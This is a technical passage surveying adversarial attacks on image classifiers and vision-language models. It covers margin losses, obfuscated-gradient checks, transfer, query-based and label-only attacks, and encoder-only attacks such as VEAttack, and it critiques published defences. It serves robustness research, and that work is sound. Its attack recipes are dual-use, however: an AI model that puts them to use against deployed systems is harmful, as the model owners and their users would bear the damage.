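The attack starts at $(0, -1)$, where the logits are 1, 0 and 0, and class 1 is correct. The attacker has an $L_2$ budget of 0.8. Raising $x_2$ lowers the true class's logit. Changing $x_1$ raises one rival's logit and lowers the other's by the same amount, so its two effects on the loss cancel at the starting point.

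| Perturbation | Logits | $p_y$ | Loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 0) | 0.576 | 0.551 | correct |
| Maximum of cross-entropy, $(0, 0.8)$ | (0.2, 0, 0) | 0.379 | 0.970 | correct |
| Maximum of the margin, $(0.566, 0.566)$ | (0.434, −0.566, 0.566) | 0.399 | 0.920 | wrong |

The cross-entropy attack uses the whole perturbation budget to push the true class down, because that lowers $p_y$ the most. The margin attack uses part of the budget to raise a single rival, which then overtakes the true class. No change of optimiser or numerical precision would fix this for cross-entropy. Switching to another divergence from the one-hot label that depends only on $p_y$, such as total variation or chi-squared, would not help either, because these are also maximised where $p_y$ is smallest.

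This counterexample depends on the norm. Under an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.6, the attacker can change both inputs by the full amount, and cross-entropy is highest at $(\pm 0.6, 0.6)$, where the classifier is wrong. FGSM still misses these points because the derivative with respect to $x_1$ is exactly zero at the starting point, so the step is $(0, 0.6)$.

To avoid the problem, Robey and colleagues maximise $z_j - z_y$ separately for each wrong class $j$ and keep the largest maximum. If it is positive, the attacker has an adversarial example, and if it is negative, none exists within the budget. This guarantee requires exact maxima, which gradient steps on a deep network do not provide.

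In practice, the difference was a few percentage points. A PGD-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 kept 46.7% accuracy under ten steps of PGD on cross-entropy, 45.9% under forty steps, and 43.6% under ten steps of the margin attack. The margin attack runs once for each wrong class, so ten steps take 90 gradient computations per image on CIFAR-10, and the same attack on ImageNet would need 999 runs per image. On nine of the strongest networks from the RobustBench leaderboard, thirty steps of the margin attack came within 0.03 to 0.17 points of AutoAttack in about a fifth of the time.

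Robey and colleagues conclude that the attacker should maximise the margin while the defender still minimises cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is a sounder objective for the defender than for the attacker, because a low enough loss guarantees a correct prediction. Under Auto-PGD, training this way gave about the same robust accuracy as PGD training at the best checkpoint (44.3% against 44.4%) and higher robust accuracy at the end of training (44.1% against 42.6%).

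### Obfuscated gradients

Some defences make gradients useless through their design. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, called this problem obfuscated gradients, a form of gradient masking, and described three kinds. Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, for example when the defence rounds pixel values before classifying the image. Stochastic gradients change from one computation to the next because the defence includes random steps, such as resizing the image by a random amount. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when the defence passes the image through a very long computation, which can make the derivatives too small or too large to use.

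If a defence includes a step without a useful derivative, the attacker runs the real step on the forward pass and substitutes a smooth approximation on the backward pass. If the defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. If it involves a very long computation, the attacker can sometimes use a change of variables to avoid differentiating through it.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference that were claimed to resist white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers' new attacks defeated six of them completely and one partially. PGD training was one of the two that did not rely on obfuscated gradients.

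"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" lists warning signs that a tester can check without knowing how a defence works. It is a warning sign if one-step attacks beat many-step attacks, if black-box attacks beat white-box ones, or if random search finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss. Another is an attack that still fails on some images however large the budget.

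### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

A defence from June 2026 shows several of these signs. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by reinforcement learning. For each image, the network picked a label, half the time according to its predicted probabilities and half the time completely at random. It received a reward of 1 for the correct label and 0 for any other, and training raised the probability of rewarded labels. Zou and colleagues expected this noisier training to produce gradients that an attacker could not follow.

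Reinforcement learning here amounts to supervised training that randomly skips images, especially those the network is less likely to classify correctly. Only a correct label earns a reward and causes an update, which is exactly the cross-entropy update. With ten classes, the chance of an update is $0.5\,p_y + 0.05$. The reinforcement learning method also ran for 2,000 epochs, compared with 100 for the supervised networks. A supervised run of the same length would show whether the rewards or the extra training caused the difference.

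Zou and colleagues attacked a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with 250 steps of $L_2$ PGD, each of length 0.3. Clean accuracy was 90.7% for the supervised version and 88.5% for the reinforcement-learning version. Under attack, the accuracies were:

| $L_2$ budget | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 53.86% | 25.37% | 17.59% | 14.26% | 5.00% |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.17% | 70.11% | 69.05% | 65.52% | 55.77% |

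The main result is in the last column, 56% against 5%. A budget of 7.0 is very large. It allows a root-mean-square change of 32/255 per value, whereas a common $L_2$ budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. It is suspicious that an undefended network keeps more than half its accuracy under such an attack, and that quadrupling the budget from 0.5 to 2.0 lowers accuracy by only two percentage points.

Their $L_\infty$ results show that the 56% reflects a failure of the $L_2$ attack. An $L_\infty$ perturbation of 16/255 on all 3,072 values has an $L_2$ length of at most 3.48, so it also fits within an $L_2$ budget of 3.5. PGD with sign steps at 16/255 reduced the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 4.18%. If both tests used the same trained network, its true robust accuracy at an $L_2$ budget of 3.5 or more is at most 4.18%, far below the 65.52% and 55.77% in the table. The sign attack cut the supervised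 network's accuracy to 0.29%, so the $L_2$ attack failed on that network too, though less badly. At 8/255, the two networks scored 15.76% and 13.35%, so little of the supposed advantage remains.

Zou and colleagues argue that taking the sign discards the gradient information that reinforcement learning disrupts. They measured the cosine between successive gradients during the $L_2$ attack and found it was about 0.8 for the supervised network and −0.2 for the reinforcement learning network. A negative cosine means that successive gradients partly oppose each other, so each step partly undoes the one before it. The fixed step length of 0.3 may have been too long for this network, in which case shorter steps would make the attack stronger.

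Results for other networks in the study also suggest that the attack was weak. A supervised ResNet-18 with no defence kept 46.1% accuracy at the budget of 7.0, and a pretrained one kept 67.6%. Zou and colleagues attribute this to smoother representations in deeper networks. Saturation is another possible cause, since these networks fitted at least 99.9% of their training images and were probably very confident.

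AutoAttack removed nearly all the difference between the two training methods. Zou and colleagues give the attack's budget as 7.0 without naming a norm, so the figures in the table below can be compared with each other but not with the PGD results. Two of the networks were also trained adversarially, with FGSM perturbations of 3/255 in the TRADES objective.

| Training | APGD-CE | Square Attack | PGD examples from the supervised network |
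|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 15.42% | 11.60% | 5.81% |
| Reinforcement learning | 16.71% | 11.96% | 8.29% |
| Supervised, adversarial | 24.87% | 19.55% | 9.53% |
| Reinforcement learning, adversarial | 36.27% | 32.41% | 30.88% |

The Square Attack column probably shows the accuracy left after all four parts of AutoAttack, although Zou and colleagues read it as the result of a separate black-box attack. Their figures for APGD-T and FAB are identical for every network, which would make sense if each attack ran only on images that survived the previous ones. It is therefore unclear how Square Attack would perform alone.

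The clearest sign of masking is in the last column. Adversarial examples made on the supervised network cut the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8.29%, but examples made with its own gradients left it at 48.84%, so an attacker without the parameters did much better than one who had them. Zou and colleagues accept that the adversarial examples still exist and that reinforcement learning alone only makes them harder to find.

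They recommend combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the combined model did hold up better under AutoAttack than its supervised counterpart, but it also had 20 times as many epochs of adversarial training. Its advantage was small on the other two datasets. After all four attacks, its accuracy was 15.14% on CIFAR-100, compared with 13.95% for the supervised model, and 8.94% on ImageNet-100, compared with 8.08%. Its clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 was 12 points lower.

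Only one of these attacks took the defence into account, and it worked. In it, the attacker switches to a supervised network, which Zou and colleagues describe as the natural response of an attacker who knows that direct gradients will fail. They used standard PGD and AutoAttack, and they acknowledge that attacks designed for networks trained by reinforcement learning might reveal further weaknesses. An $L_2$ attack with shorter steps, several random starts and a margin loss would be an easy first test.

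## Attacks without the model's parameters

To compute an FGSM perturbation, an attacker needs the network's architecture and weights, any preprocessing before the first layer, and a usable derivative at every step from the pixels to the loss. The attacker also needs a label, but the model's own prediction can serve as one. Ignoring the parameters can help when the gradients are misleading, as with the classifiers that Zou and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. But most attackers who work without the parameters don't have access to them, so they must find a substitute for the gradient.

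### Levels of access

In a query, the attacker sends the model one image and reads its output. *SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, distinguishes levels of access by what the model returns.

| What the attacker sees | What replaces the gradient | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of all classes | Changes in the probabilities when the image changes slightly | Often hundreds or thousands of queries per image |
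| Probabilities of the top few classes | The same, if the class that matters is on the list | Little extra for untargeted attacks, much more for targeted ones |
| The top label only | The distance at which the label changes | Tens to thousands of queries for untargeted attacks; targeted ones often fail |
| Nothing before the final attempt | The gradient of another model | No queries, but success depends on how similar the models are |

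An untargeted attack loses little if the model returns only its top class and that class's probability. The KL divergence from the one-hot label depends only on $p_y$, and as long as the prediction is correct, the top probability is $p_y$. Once another class takes first place, the attack has succeeded. (A margin loss also needs the runner-up's score.)

A targeted attack is much harder at this level, because the target's probability is usually missing from the list. Suya and colleagues found only one published attack designed for this case. They built a better one from Square Attack, the random search in AutoAttack, but their attack mostly did worse than one that uses only the label. Existing methods evidently make poor use of the added probability information.

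Most published attacks that use a surrogate model assume that its training data closely resemble the target's. Suya and colleagues found no attack designed for an attacker who has plenty of data that only partly resemble the target's, though they think this may be the most relevant case in practice.

### Using another model's gradient

An attacker who cannot query the target can run FGSM on a surrogate model whose weights they have and hope that the target also misclassifies the resulting examples. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this transfer in 2014 between an ordinary maxout network and an adversarially trained one. Examples generated with the ordinary network caused a 19.6% error rate on the adversarially trained one. Examples generated with the adversarially trained network caused a 40.9% error rate on the ordinary one, less than half of the 89.4% that FGSM achieved with the ordinary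 network's own weights.

Perturbations transfer better when the surrogate is more similar to the target model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random seeds. When they computed perturbations against just one of the networks, the ensemble of all twelve misclassified 87.9% of the perturbed images.

They also tested the maxout network's adversarial examples on a softmax classifier with no hidden layer. The softmax classifier gave the same wrong class for 54.6% of the examples that fooled the maxout network. When both models were wrong, their answers matched 84.6% of the time, which implies that the softmax classifier misclassified about 65% of the examples. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that networks trained on the same task all resemble one linear classifier and therefore share its weaknesses.

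That explanation fits large networks less well. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu and colleagues compared five ImageNet networks and found that the cosine between different networks' input gradients was close to zero, yet untargeted examples transferred well. After a single step along the $L_2$ gradient, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 on the 0-to-255 scale, the other networks classified only 7–25% of the images correctly. These perturbations were large, and a cosine close to zero can still be well above chance, because two unrelated directions in 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003. Liu and colleagues also found that the boundaries around the correct class nearly coincided across networks in a plane through one of the images.

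Targeted examples hardly transferred at all. The attack always succeeded on the network that the attacker used, but at most 4% of the images received the target label from another network. Liu and colleagues improved this by attacking four networks at once, minimising

$$-\log\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} p_t^{(i)}\Big),$$

where $p_t^{(i)}$ is the probability that network $i$ gives the target. This is the KL divergence from the target's one-hot label to the average prediction. The fifth network then gave the target label to 11–46% of the images, depending on which network they left out. For untargeted attacks, its accuracy fell to 6% or less, even with smaller perturbations.

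The loss can be low even if one network gives the target label no probability. If the other three give it probability 1, the loss is only $-\log 0.75 = 0.29$. Accordingly, even networks in the ensemble gave the target label to only 63–99% of the images.

Using the ensemble did not improve one-step targeted attacks. A single step can only reach images on one line through the original image, and few classes lie on that line. Liu and colleagues found at most 21 of the 1,000 labels even in a whole plane containing the VGG-16 network's gradient direction.

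If no suitable surrogate exists, an attacker who can query the target can train one. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues did this in 2016 by generating synthetic images, labelling them with the target's answers, and training a substitute on them. Biggio and colleagues had earlier done something similar with 100 labelled files. The 2016 experiments used small datasets, including handwritten digits and traffic signs. Suya and colleagues report that such substitutes fail for complex image classification, and that a newer method takes at least four million queries for a CIFAR-10 model. The attacker makes these queries only once and can then use the substitute to attack any number of images.

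### Whether one step still transfers best

In 2016, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* reported that one-step examples transfer better than iterative ones, and recommended one-step examples for black-box attacks. The table shows one of its comparisons, at $\varepsilon = 16$ on the 0-to-255 scale, between two Inception v3 networks that differ in their random initialisation and the order of their training images.

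| Attack on network A | Error of A | Error of B | Error of B on examples that fooled A |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Basic iterative method | 78% | 51% | 46% |
| Iterative, towards the least likely class | 100% | 32% | 13% |

The recommendation is based mainly on the last column, which counts only images that A classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. This favours FGSM, because an attack that fools A less often may succeed mostly on images that are easy to disturb. Over all images, FGSM's lead over the basic iterative method is one point here, and between 2 and 10 points for the other pairs of networks. If an error means the true class is missing from B's top five, the lead is larger, with 28% against 17%. The third attack hardly transfers, since the 32% includes the roughly 22% of images that Inception v3 gets wrong without any attack.

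Liu and colleagues found a similar small advantage for a single step. Averaged over all pairs of different networks, the target's accuracy was 18% after one $L_2$ gradient step and 20% after 100 steps of an optimiser, with perturbations of about the same size. The sign step did worse than the unsigned step, but Liu and colleagues compared the two at equal root-mean-square size, and the unsigned gradient is the better direction for a given $L_2$ size.

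*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* suggests that iterative attacks overfit to the surrogate, finding perturbations that depend on its particular weights. Later attacks counter this by smoothing the gradient over several steps or randomly transforming the image before each one. When Suya and colleagues ran such attacks for longer than usual, the targeted success rate of one of them against a DenseNet rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. The examples had fooled the surrogates almost immediately, so an attacker who stopped then would have missed most of the improvement.

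These experiments compared iterative attacks with each other, not with FGSM. Still, one-step targeted examples almost never transferred in the 2016 experiments, so a success rate of 80% rules out the old finding as a general rule. That finding describes plain iterative attacks with few steps. Overfitting still occurs. Against an adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten steps and then declined, while the loss on the surrogates kept rising.

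### Estimating the gradient from probabilities

If the model returns probabilities, the attacker can measure a derivative instead of calculating it. Let $u_i$ be the vector that is 1 at pixel value $i$ and 0 elsewhere. For a small step $h$,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h u_i) - L(x - h u_i)}{2h} .$$

For the first pixel of the four-pixel image, $h = 0.01$ gives −1.238, which matches the exact derivative to three decimals. A one-sided difference, using $L(x + hu_i) - L(x)$, gives −1.229 because the loss's curvature affects the estimate.

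Backpropagation computes every derivative in one backward pass, whereas estimating them with two-sided differences takes two queries per input value, or 301,056 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. FGSM uses only the signs of the derivatives, so one-sided differences are usually accurate enough, but a single step still takes 150,529 queries.

ZOO, an attack by Chen, Zhang and colleagues from 2017, estimated derivatives this way, one coordinate at a time. In 2018 Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues used random directions that change the whole image. With $n$ Gaussian directions $u_i$ and a small distance $\sigma$, the estimate is

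$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{L(x + \sigma u_i) - L(x - \sigma u_i)}{2\sigma}\, u_i .$$

Each fraction measures the slope along one direction, and their sum gives a rough gradient. For an image with $d$ values and a nearly linear loss, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is about $\sqrt{n/(n+d+1)}$. With $d = 150{,}528$, the cosine is 0.018 for 100 queries ($n = 50$) and 0.18 for 10,000 queries ($n = 5{,}000$). A step along the estimate raises the loss by that fraction of the increase from a white-box $L_2$ step of the same length. The attacker therefore does better to take many steps with rough gradients than one step with an accurate gradient.

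Square Attack uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. In one comparison by Suya and colleagues, it succeeded on every image after an average of 2,317 queries. The newer attack ODS-RGF averaged 1,242 queries and succeeded on 97.7% of images, but it also used four surrogate models, which Square Attack did not have. Suya and colleagues also tested Square Attack with the same surrogates. They first tried adversarial examples made on the surrogates, then ran the search only on the images where these failed. This succeeded on every image with an average of 117 queries, so ODS-RGF's lower query count was mostly due to its surrogates, not a better search method.

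### When the model returns only a label

A single label has no slope to measure, since it stays the same for almost every small change. The attacker can instead choose a direction $v$ and measure how far the image must move before the label changes:

$$r(v) = \min\{\, r > 0 : \text{the label of } x + rv \text{ differs from } y \,\} .$$

If the label changes only once along a given direction, ten rounds of binary search find the distance to that change to within about a thousandth of the search range. The attacker then looks for the direction with the smallest distance.

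For an $L_\infty$ attack, it is enough to consider directions made of $+1$s and $-1$s. In a linear classifier with two classes, let $m$ be the true class's lead and $w$ the gradient of the other logit minus the true one. Moving a distance $r$ along $v$ reduces the lead by $r\,(w \cdot v)$, so if $w \cdot v$ is positive,

$$r(v) = \frac{m}{w \cdot v} .$$

This distance is smallest for $v = \text{sign}(w)$, the FGSM direction, so the attacker can find that direction from labels alone by flipping the signs of entries in $v$ and keeping the flips that bring the boundary closer.

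In the four-pixel image, brightening every pixel never changes the label. If the attacker darkens the first pixel and brightens the rest, the label changes at a distance of 0.1. Flipping the second pixel's sign as well moves the boundary out of reach, so the attacker undoes that flip. Flipping the third sign shortens the distance to 0.056, so the attacker keeps it. Flipping the fourth lengthens the distance to 0.071, so the attacker undoes it. The final signs are $(-,+,-,+)$, the same as FGSM's.

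A photograph has far too many values for this. An earlier attack called RayS first flips large blocks, then smaller and smaller ones. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the result approaches FGSM's direction if the errors in choosing blocks stay small.

The paper also bounds how many random sign vectors an attacker would have to try to reach a cosine similarity of 0.1 with a CIFAR-10 gradient. It prints the bound as $1.5^{13}$, which is about 195, but its formula gives $1.5 \times 10^{13}$. The bound is loose. A normal approximation gives closer to 50 million, which is still too many for random guessing to be practical.

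The attack can work even if many of the signs are wrong. If a share $a$ of them is correct and the derivatives have similar sizes, the predicted gain is $2a - 1$ times FGSM's, so 60% correct signs give a fifth of the full gain. Liu, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that recovering the signs of the largest 20–30% of the derivatives is enough for success rates above 70%.

Their own attack, DPAttack, starts from a better direction than RayS. Without using any queries, it generates a blocky pattern of signs with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as the image. On a ResNet-50, the average distance to the boundary was 0.078 along this pattern and 0.518 along RayS's starting direction. The search then flips runs of equal signs together, which leaves about 6,000 to 20,000 units to search instead of 150,000 values. The table compares DPAttack's success rates with those of ADBA, the strongest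 earlier attack in the comparison, for untargeted attacks on 200 ImageNet images with $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

| Queries allowed per image | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |

None of these attacks uses a surrogate, so the comparison is fair by Suya and colleagues' standard. The advantage is large at 50 queries but shrinks to four points at 1,000, which is within the noise. Another attack in the same experiment appeared to get worse with more queries, falling from 25.5% at 500 to 22.0% at 1,000.

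Attacks limited to 1,000 queries were much less effective against adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, the two versions of DPAttack succeeded on 21.0% and 22.5% of images, compared with 20.5% for RayS. On ImageNet, they succeeded on 48.5% and 50.5%, and RayS on 44.5%. Targeted attacks are also harder. Suya and colleagues put the best label-only success rate at 20% after 10,000 queries, while attacks with access to all the probabilities almost always succeed with that many.

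### Searching fewer directions

Attackers can also save queries by avoiding directions that are unlikely to matter. *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that the input gradient is a weighted sum of the logits' gradients. There is one logit per class, so with $K$ classes the sum combines at most $K$ vectors, far fewer than the number of pixels.

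This is true but of limited use to a black-box attacker, because the $K$ vectors change with the image and the attacker doesn't know them. The sign of the gradient also generally lies outside their span, so the argument doesn't cover FGSM's perturbation. The useful claim is the empirical one that different models and images share enough directions for an attacker to learn them elsewhere.

To test it, Liu, Shi and colleagues computed gradients for 9,000 unrelated images on a DenseNet and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it, on them. They then drew the random directions for existing attacks from the compressed space. Their best-known result is for HopSkipJump, a label-only attack, with an $L_2$ budget of 2 against a classifier of bird species. On 100 images, the original attack took about 10,000 queries to lower accuracy to 66%, and the version with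 the autoencoder took fewer than 1,000.

The attack improved most on the birds, where the median distance to an adversarial example fell from 2.64 to about 0.8. The distance fell only from 1.63 to about 1.1 for a vision transformer on ImageNet, and from 2.94 to about 2.5 for a classifier of car models. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, which finds the best linear subspace, the attack did no better than the original. So the linear subspace in their proof cannot by itself explain the improvement.

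The attacker in this experiment also has a reference model and thousands of images that plain HopSkipJump does not use. Suya and colleagues warn about such unequal comparisons. When the reference and target models share labels, as on ImageNet, a fairer baseline would first try adversarial examples made on the reference model. The extra requirements are modest, though. With 1,000 auxiliary images, the median distance for a bird classifier trained from scratch was 0.72, compared with 1.81 for plain HopSkipJump.

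### Access to part of a model

An attacker may know only some of a model's weights. Many vision-language models, which answer questions about images, combine a publicly available vision encoder with a separate language model. The encoder produces a feature vector for each patch of the image, and a projection layer converts these vectors into inputs for the language model.

*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attacks such models using only the encoder. It runs 100 steps of PGD to lower the cosine similarity between the perturbed and clean patch features. The attack needs no question, label or language model, so one perturbed image works for every task. Like the divergence in virtual adversarial training, this objective has zero gradient at the clean image, so a single FGSM step from that image would do nothing.

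If the projection is linear with matrix $W$, a change $\Delta z$ in the features changes the language model's input by at least $\sigma_{\min}(W)\,\|\Delta z\|$, where $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is the smallest factor by which $W$ stretches any vector. Mei and colleagues argue from this bound that the damage must carry through to the language model. If $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is above zero, the bound guarantees that the language model's input changes, but its answer may not change.

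At $\varepsilon = 4/255$, the average caption score over three models fell from 104.8 to 5.8. Accuracy fell from 33.3% to 8.1% on questions about text in images, and from 66.2% to 36.3% on general questions. For question answering, the abstract gives only the result on text in images, a relative drop of 75.7%.

Mei and colleagues also compared three ways to measure the change in features, using the model LLaVA-1.5-7B. Lower scores mean a stronger attack.

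| Loss | Captions, 2/255 | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, 2/255 | Questions, 4/255 | Object hallucination test, 2/255 | Object hallucination test, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 46.9 | 39.6 | 56.1 | 53.6 | 62.1 | 64.3 |
| KL divergence | 70.0 | 34.3 | 59.4 | 33.2 | 70.0 | 60.5 |
| Cosine similarity | 10.8 | 7.1 | 42.9 | 38.4 | 47.5 | 42.8 |

The paper describes cosine similarity as consistently the strongest measure, but KL divergence did better on general questions at the larger budget, 4/255. KL also beat Euclidean distance on every task at that budget, though it was the weakest of the three on every task at the smaller one. These results are weak evidence about KL divergence as an objective for classifiers. Features are not probabilities, so the attacker must first normalise them, and the result depends on the normalisation used. A one-hot label would make the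 choice of measure irrelevant, but this attack has no such label.

An attacker who makes perturbations on a standard encoder has to know which encoder the model uses. Perturbations made on standard CLIP at 16/255 lowered the caption score of Qwen-VL, which has a different encoder, only from 138.5 to 131.2. Perturbations made on an adversarially trained version of CLIP lowered it to 101.4. They also lowered MiniGPT-4's score from 96.7 to 8.9, while those made on standard CLIP lowered it to 55.2. The adversarially trained encoder is therefore a better surrogate. Mei and colleagues suggest that fooling it requires changing features that other encoders also use, while a standard encoder can be fooled through weaknesses that other encoders don't share.

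### Open weights and the realism of white-box tests

When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone who downloads them gains white-box access that the developer cannot revoke. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) uses the gradients of three such models, Gemma 3, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5, at every layer. Its attack changes the features throughout the network and pushes them towards directions that selected layers nearly erase. With 1,000 steps per image, it damaged image descriptions more than six other white-box attacks did, including one that maximised the negative log-likelihood of the model's output. On Gemma 3, however, its lead over the best of the others was at most 0.8% on one measure of similarity and 3.1% on another.

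Publishing a model's weights can also make closed models easier to attack. A closed product built on a public encoder is vulnerable to attacks like VEAttack, and public models trained on similar data can serve as surrogates. Suya and colleagues point out that a model running encrypted on a customer's machine may allow unlimited queries, even though its weights are hidden.

Critics object that white-box tests assume an unrealistic attacker when a model's weights are secret. Suya and colleagues describe black-box attacks as the more practical threat to many deployed systems, and they cite research finding that real attackers prefer cheap, easily automated methods. An attack that needs a stolen network and a thousand forward and backward passes through it doesn't fit that description.

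Defenders of white-box tests reply that these tests bound the worst case. Any perturbation that a black-box attacker finds within the budget is also available to an attacker with the weights. If no perturbation within the budget fools the model, no attacker can succeed with that budget, even if the weights leak.

The reply is correct about the exact worst case, but a particular white-box attack can fall well short of it. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, VEAttack lowered the caption score to 7.1 using only the encoder, while Auto-PGD, with access to the whole model, lowered it only to 13.1. A stronger white-box attack lowered it to 3.1. Testing with Auto-PGD alone would have underestimated the damage an attacker could do even with access to only the encoder.

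A white-box test also doesn't measure how many queries an attacker needs without the weights. DPAttack's success rate on ResNet-50 rose from 55.0% to 97.5% when the limit was raised from 50 queries per image to 1,000, but white-box accuracy doesn't depend on this limit. The owner of a closed model therefore has reason to measure both white-box accuracy and the success rate of query-based attacks, although an attacker with a good enough surrogate needs no queries.
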